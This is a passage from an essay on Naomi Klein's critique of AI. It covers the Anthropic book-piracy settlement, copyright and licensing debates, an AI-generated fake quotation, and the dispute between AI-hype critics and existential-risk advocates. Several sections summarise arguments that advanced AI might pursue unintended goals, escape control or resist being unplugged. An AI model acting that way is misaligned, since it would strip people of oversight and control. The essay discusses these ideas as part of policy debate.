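That is about four times the usual legal minimum of $750. The amount each claimant receives is slightly different. By April, owners had claimed 440,490 works, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) points out that the whole fund, less fees and expenses, goes to those who claim. The judge cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.56 million, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026):

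($1,500 million − $101.56 million) ÷ 440,490 works ≈ $3,175 per work

The lawyers asked for roughly $21 million more for expenses, which would take another $48 off the payment for each claimed book. The author and publisher divide the rest, so on an even split the author would get about $1,560.

In return, the owners gave up their claims over Anthropic's downloading and copying of the listed books before 25 August 2025. They kept any claims over its models' output and its later conduct. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* reports that the settlement is the largest copyright recovery in US history. Anthropic says neither of the two pirated collections was in the training data of any model it has released commercially. If so, the settlement was a payment for piracy rather than for the training behind Anthropic's products.

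The settlement therefore supports Klein's claim that AI companies took work without consent, but only where a company used pirated copies. Some authors also asked for licensing schemes, credit for sources in Anthropic's outputs, or deletion of the models, but the judge ruled that all of these went beyond the settlement.

### Who would gain from stronger copyright

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and critic of technology monopolies, shares much of Klein's hostility to the AI companies but doubts that copyright is the right way to fight them. Building on *Chokepoint Capitalism*, a book he wrote with Rebecca Giblin, he argues that most artists have little bargaining power because they have to sell through a handful of publishers, studios and record labels. If the law gave artists a new right to control AI training, he expects those companies would require artists to sign it over in their contracts,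 then license the work to AI developers or use it to train AI that replaces the artists.

The Ross case fits this argument well. Thomson Reuters told the appeals court that Ross's copying was "theft, not innovation", according to LawNext's *Each Side Claims the Same Recent Ruling Supports Its Position*. Klein uses the same word, but here a multinational was using it against a start-up that had closed in 2021 and blamed the cost of the lawsuit. Under US law, employers generally own what their staff write at work, so Thomson Reuters' victory gives Westlaw's editors no automatic right to payment.

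Writers' organisations disagree about such rulings. The Authors Guild welcomed the *Bartz* settlement as a warning to companies that download pirated books. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, which denies protection to wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. Headnotes summarise public court opinions, so a broad right over them could privatise material that belongs to everyone.

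*Bartz* is partial evidence against Doctorow, because authors do receive a share of the money. But it concerns books already under contract. Publishers can ask for training rights in the next contract, and a first-time novelist has little power to refuse. Doctorow would rather give creative workers more power to bargain collectively, as Hollywood's screenwriters did in 2023, when their strike won limits on studios' use of AI.

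### Licensing, public ownership and labels

Licensing is the most direct remedy for a lack of consent, because owners can refuse or name a price. That price could be high. If a court counted each of the 10.8 million works in the OpenAI litigation separately and awarded the $750 minimum, the total would be $8.1 billion, or about $33.6 billion at the *Bartz* rate. These figures are damages rather than licence fees, but they suggest why the largest companies might cope with compulsory licensing better than start-ups or universities. Licensing would work best for the small, carefully made data sets that Klein prefers, since their makers can find the owners and ask them.

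Public ownership answers the complaint about enclosure. A public body could run its own models, or the state could take a stake in AI companies and spend the returns on the arts. Nobody would have to work out how much a particular poem contributed to a model. But writers who object to any use of their work would still have no veto, and Klein's worries about police and military uses of AI would also apply to a state-owned model.

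Labelling would address deception, but it would not give writers payment or control. Klein called for compulsory labels on AI-generated work after Amy Goodman, a host of the American news programme Democracy Now!, read out a fake quotation attributed to Klein on 30 July 2026. In the widely shared quotation, Klein appeared to accuse the AI industry of theft. The quotation was AI-generated and came from a graphic with an AI-generated picture of her and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

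Goodman corrected the error the next day with Klein as a guest. In Democracy Now!'s *Digital Doppelgangers* (2026), Klein says the text was not malicious and was based on real remarks, "just mixed and matched". It fooled many of her closest friends and colleagues, and at first she thought she had said it herself. That morning she had searched for "theft tech", her co-author Astra Taylor's phrase, which Klein had also used, and Google's Gemini pointed her to AI-generated pages as sources for the false quotation.

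Klein blames companies that create "digital doppelgangers" of people to make money from their identities. Stronger copyright would probably not have helped her, since it protects what a writer has written rather than a writer's name or opinions. A label on the graphic might have helped, if it had stayed on as people cropped and reposted the image before it reached Goodman.

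## Hype, existential risk and the left

Klein's 2023 essay was about promises that AI would bring a better world. Three weeks after it appeared, many leading AI researchers and executives signed a statement, quoted in Dispatches, that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People in the field use "existential risk" mainly to mean the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

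Some of the industry's critics think these warnings are a sales pitch too. Others on the left think dismissing them is a serious mistake.

### Boosters and doomers

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, are the best-known defenders of the first view. In their 2025 book *The AI Con*, they begin with a US Senate forum in late 2023. Senator Chuck Schumer asked everyone there for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will wipe out humanity, and the answers ranged from 0 to 90%. Bender and Hanna call such estimates "based in fantasy rather than data or empirical fact". They suspect the numbers appeal to powerful people who like to imagine themselves saving humanity but ignore the people automated systems already harm. One of their examples is Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police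 held for eleven hours in 2023 after facial recognition software matched her to footage of a car thief. She was eight months pregnant, and the thief was not visibly pregnant.

In KQED's podcast interview *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender argues that AI "boosters" and "doomers" hold the same position "with just a different twist at the end". Both say that AI is imminent and inevitable, but boosters say it will solve all our problems and doomers say it will kill us all. In her view, both advertise the product, because a system that could kill everyone must be very powerful.

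The two camps share a belief about what AI will be able to do, but they disagree about whether to develop it. Arc reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who both put the odds of catastrophe above 95%, want an indefinite worldwide ban on frontier AI research. A frontier AI company that took their advice would have to close its main business.

Hanna answers that many doomers work in the industry. She cites *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings, one of which is human extinction, and says that its lead author works at OpenAI. But the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left the company in 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly. Her charge does fit executives who warn about AI and keep building it. In a passage quoted by the design magazine Eye, Bender and Hanna say one would expect people who care about humanity's future to be working for decarbonisation, but that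 they instead see "a mad dash towards ever-larger models".

The complaint about distraction is separate, since even a real danger can take attention away from other problems. The technology writer Paris Marx made this complaint in the newsletter Disconnect in 2023 about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google to speak more freely about the threat he saw in AI. Marx objected that the coverage ignored employers' growing power over their employees. To show that this harmed anyone, Marx would need an example, such as legislators dropping a measure on workplace surveillance because they were focused on the risk of extinction.

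### Klein on glitches, bailouts and a "digital god"

In *How the War Department Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, an episode of their podcast recorded in February, Bender and Hanna (2026) discussed the American military's use of AI with Klein. The Pentagon had announced GenAI.mil, a platform that would give its staff access to Google's Gemini and later to other models. Klein argued that AI companies "don't have a business model that makes any sense", because people "don't even wanna use it to make shopping lists". In her view, the military contracts are a bailout, because the companies have run out of consumer products and are turning to the state.

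She also said that AI "isn't getting better" at avoiding hallucinations. When the hosts read out the Pentagon's statement that Gemini would check its answers against Google Search, which "dramatically reduces" the problem, Klein called it nonsense: "If they could do that, they would reduce it for everyone." Errors matter more in military use than in a consumer chatbot. She fears that the armed forces can use AI without any penalty for mistakes, an "infinite margin of error" that no operator of driverless cars in San Francisco would have. Officers could also bomb a building on a machine's recommendation and then blame the machine.

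*End Times Fascism*, which Klein wrote with the filmmaker and activist Astra Taylor, came out in September 2026. In The Intercept's *Apocalypse Now* (2026), Taylor describes the book's subject as an uneasy alliance of religious fundamentalists, technologists who want to speed up AI, and nationalists who treat immigration as an existential threat. Each group thinks the world is going to ruin and expects to survive. Klein says that Sam Altman tells a version of this story when he talks of summoning a "digital god". In the story, a golden city follows the destruction, so nobody needs to worry about covering the world with data centres. Jeremy Williams's *Book review* (2026) quotes Klein and Taylor's judgement that the industry's fervour resembles "an ecstatic religious faith" more than a forecast based on science or markets.

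In 2023 Klein said that utopian promises hid a theft. By 2026 she thought they also made catastrophe acceptable to people who expected to escape it. This is a larger claim about motive and harder to prove, because people may use religious language about their products for effect. Even if their religious fervour is sincere, their forecasts about AI could still be true.

NPR's *'End Times Fascism' looks at supremacist groups uniting around end-of-the-world ideas* (2026) calls the book "brilliant". The reviewer says it finally explained to her why some people want to feed the fire, and she singles out its reporting from Boxtown, a mostly Black neighbourhood of Memphis where Elon Musk built his Colossus supercomputer. According to the book, nitrogen dioxide, which irritates the lungs, rose by 79% there within months.

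The novelist Will Self (2026), in *The Machine No Longer Needs a Master*, thinks that Klein and Taylor have mistaken a convergence for a movement. AI companies demand more energy because their competitors do, and governments subsidise AI because they fear falling behind other countries. Fossil fuel firms then exploit the new demand. Each responds to the others, and "Nobody needs to intend the totality". This is a good objection in the case of AI, because an executive with no interest in digital gods would probably build the same data centre if they faced the same rivals and investors. Klein has described an arms race herself, so she could accept most of Self's account, but on that account the apocalyptic beliefs explain much less.

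Klein does not treat every warning about AI as hype. In *Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor*, an October 2026 interview for the British magazine Prospect, Irfan and Ferber quote her on "real planetary-scale risks" that the fascists of the 1930s did not know, among which she names nuclear weapons, climate change and AI. She seems to be thinking mainly of armies using unreliable software, since she pointed out in February that the keepers of the Doomsday Clock had cited military AI among their reasons for moving it closer to midnight. That is a different danger from a superintelligence that escapes control, but it could also kill a very large number of people.

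### Demand and error rates

Klein's claim about demand was wrong when she made it. *The left is missing out on AI*, a 2026 essay in the AI policy publication Transformer, notes that the leading laboratories' revenues have been growing five- to tenfold a year and that no consumer technology has spread faster than ChatGPT.

People may use AI and still dislike it. Salon cites a Pew poll in which 16% of Americans expected AI to be good for society and 40% expected it to be bad. Klein may have mistaken this hostility for a lack of customers.

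A better version of her argument is that demand, though large, is too small to pay for the investment. The novelist Cory Doctorow takes roughly this view in his new book, *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI*. He told Salon in June that the AI bubble had doubled in a year, from $700 billion to $1.4 trillion, and he wants it to burst before it doubles again. He attributes the bubble to the way investors value shares. A share is a claim on future earnings, so when a company has sold to nearly everyone and stops growing, its share price collapses. A growing company can also buy other firms with its own shares instead of cash. Large technology companies therefore always need to give investors a new reason to expect growth, and replacing workers is the biggest one available. Fast-growing revenue doesn't refute this argument, because a business can multiply its sales and never earn back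 what it spent.

The size of the investment also makes it hard to describe military contracts as a bailout. GenAI.mil is meant for about three million people. If the Pentagon paid $20 a month for each, a common price for a chatbot subscription, it would spend:

3 million × $20 × 12 months = $720 million a year

That is about 0.1% of the roughly $700 billion that the largest technology companies expected to invest in 2026. Weapons contracts pay better, and Klein thinks the companies want to take over business from Lockheed Martin. But Lockheed's entire annual revenue, a little over $70 billion, is only about a tenth of that $700 billion. Bender remarked in the same conversation that Google was "sitting on piles of money" and had not needed rescuing until it chose to bet on AI. State contracts may matter a lot to a small defence start-up, and they give every AI company political protection,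 but they cannot replace ordinary customers.

The evidence on errors was also against Klein. OpenAI's newer model had already given about a third as many wrong answers on SimpleQA as the older one, mainly because it declined to answer far more often. An officer should want a system to do that when it is uncertain.

Klein also wrongly infers that companies would reduce errors for everyone if they could. The method that Kalai and colleagues tried on Gemini reduces errors but also eliminates some correct answers, so a company that wants to top the accuracy rankings has a commercial reason not to use it. Her concern about weapons remains valid, because an error rate that falls by two-thirds can still be far too high for choosing what to bomb.

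### Can AI be useless and still take jobs?

Transformer accuses the left of holding two incompatible beliefs, that AI is a fake and that bosses are about to replace everyone with it. The essay calls the resulting picture "practically Cubist". Its examples are Doctorow, who says that employers are firing productive workers and installing "janky AI", and Bender and Hanna, who write that AI will not take your job but will make it "a lot shittier".

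Doctorow argues convincingly that whether a worker keeps a job depends on what the employer believes about the software, and the employer hears about it from a salesman. In the Salon interview he adds that many bosses are easy to persuade because they resent depending on people who understand the work better than they do. The software can therefore sell without being good enough to do the work.

Many institutions have bought bad tools. Klein and her hosts discussed a New York City chatbot that gave out false information. Reporters exposed the problem in 2024, but the chatbot was still running in January 2026, when the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, planned to close it to save money. They also discussed a police force whose report-writing software recorded that an officer had turned into a frog, because *The Princess and the Frog* was playing in the background.

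So the two beliefs are consistent, but both can be true only where bad service goes unpunished. A restaurant that replaced its cooks with a machine that burned the food would lose its customers. City governments, health insurers and monopolies can keep providing bad service for much longer, as can any firm whose rivals make the same mistake at the same time. Doctorow expects the damage to outlast the software, because workers' shared knowledge of how to do the job is hard to rebuild once they have gone.

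A tool that works is a harder case for these critics. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?*, a review in the American socialist magazine, begins with a software engineer who has come to dread the question "Why don't you just give it to Claude?" When his team cannot solve a problem, he gives it to Anthropic's model, which produces an impressive solution within minutes. He minds that his colleagues no longer treat him as an authority and that he now feels replaceable, though he doesn't mind the solution itself. One anecdote proves little about employment, and the studies so far find almost no net loss of jobs. But if experiences like his are common, critics who tell workers that AI can't do their jobs are giving them bad advice. A union that expects the software to fail will bargain to keep jobs open until it does, while one that expects it to succeed will ask for a share of the gains,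 shorter hours or a say over whether to install it.

### Lovely's case for taking the danger seriously

The book reviewed in Jacobin is *Obsolete*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, who wrote the magazine's January 2024 cover story on AI. Lovely's politics are close to Klein's. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, a summary in his newsletter, also called *Obsolete*, Lovely writes that he worked on the story for five months and interviewed or corresponded with three dozen people, including critics of AI's present harms such as Joy Buolamwini and Deborah Raji.

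Lovely starts by arguing that capitalists want an obedient machine that could do any job, because it would need no wages and could never join a union. If such machines could also do scientific research, companies could run millions of copies, some of which would work on better machines, and the systems might soon be far more capable than people. They could be dangerous without hating anyone, just as the builders of a hydroelectric dam, in an example Lovely borrows from Stephen Hawking, flood an anthill without any malice toward the ants. To those who say that people could just unplug such a system, Lovely replies that by then it might be the most valuable thing in existence, and as hard to unplug as the New York Stock Exchange.

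The article also partly supports Klein and Taylor. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has reportedly dismissed efforts to protect humanity from AI as "speciesist", and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has said that "we should not resist succession". Klein and Taylor treat such remarks as evidence of a dangerous faith. Lovely agrees that the remarks are alarming but asks whether the machines these people describe could exist. Lovely complains that socialists who refuse to ask that question are "ceding their seat at the table".

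### Does Klein's argument count against existential risk?

Klein's distrust of corporate motives gives a reader a reason to ignore what executives say about extinction, but no reason to think extinction less likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows why:

odds of danger after a warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it is not)

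Suppose executives would warn of extinction whether or not the danger was real, because the warning attracts investors. Then the warning is not evidence either way, and someone who thought the probability of extinction was 5% before hearing Altman should still think it is 5% afterwards. The warning would count against the danger only if executives were more likely to give it when the danger was unreal, and nobody has shown that. Warnings from people who gain less by them deserve more weight. Hinton, for example, left Google to speak freely, although a sincere expert can also be wrong.

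The executives may believe their own warnings and still keep building AI, because a company that thinks the technology is dangerous may also think that a rival will build it anyway, and that by stopping alone it would only lose its place in the race. People often take the continued building as a sign that the executives don't believe the warnings. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who directs a Cambridge research programme on AI, told Transformer how it looks to newcomers: "Either they're complete psychopaths or they don't really believe that." Altman once said that AI would probably end the world but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". The remark raises doubts about his motives, but it does not suggest that he disbelieves the warnings.

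Worry about losing control of AI depends on three premises: developers can build systems that outperform people at most important tasks, those systems will sometimes pursue goals that nobody intended, and competition will push companies to build and release them before anyone knows how to control them. Klein's essay strongly supports the last premise, since she describes companies that move fast, overwhelm regulators and put profit first. If she is right that executives cannot be trusted with other people's books, it makes little sense to trust them with a technology that might escape their control.

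Klein's argument has little to do with unintended goals. It conflicts with the case for worrying about AI only over AI's capabilities, where the sceptics' position has become much weaker. Transformer points out that n+1, a left-wing literary magazine, predicted in autumn 2025 that AI's progress would stall, a few weeks before three new models made a large advance. Anthropic has since delayed a model because its leaders feared how well it could hack computers.

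Bender holds that a system trained only on the form of language "cannot in principle" learn meaning, so no improvement in performance could change her mind. Transformer compares people who infer from her argument that AI is unimportant to those who once said that carbon dioxide, at 0.04% of the atmosphere, was too scarce to warm the planet. The comparison is harsh, but the reasoning is sound, because even if Bender is right about meaning, a program that understands nothing in her sense could still break into a power station.

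Unreliable AI is dangerous too, for different reasons. Doctorow recalls that in the 1980s he feared an early-warning system would mistake a flock of birds for missiles. He concludes that "The problem is the nukes", and would worry about any automatic system with access to them. The AI risk remains, though, because a hasty military could connect new models to old weapons.

### Where the camps agree

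Lovely argues that the quarrel between people who fear extinction and people who fight present harms hides a more important divide, between those trying to make AI profitable and those trying to make it humane. The two camps' proposals offer some evidence for this. *End Times Fascism* calls for moratoriums on data centres, a cap on wealth and nuclear disarmament, and Klein wants a disarmament movement that would also confront the concentration of technological power. Jacobin's review of *Obsolete* says that managing the risks will mean challenging the industry's power. The fight has already produced unusual alliances. Musk has sided with the Service Employees International Union, a large American trade union, against the Democrat Nancy Pelosi and Marc Andreessen.

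The quarrel continues. When Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on AI's existential threat with Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, Bender and Hanna (2026) deplored Sanders's "descent into doomerism" in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*. Doctorow opposes a moratorium on AI because he thinks treating it as an extraordinary technology, even an extraordinarily bad one, helps inflate the bubble. He would rather prosecute people who bomb hospitals, whether or not software chose the target.

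The proposals would also protect different people. A moratorium on data centres would spare places like Boxtown and slow the training of larger models, but armies could still put existing models into weapons. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want would stop frontier research but not police use of the kind of software that misidentified Porcha Woodruff.
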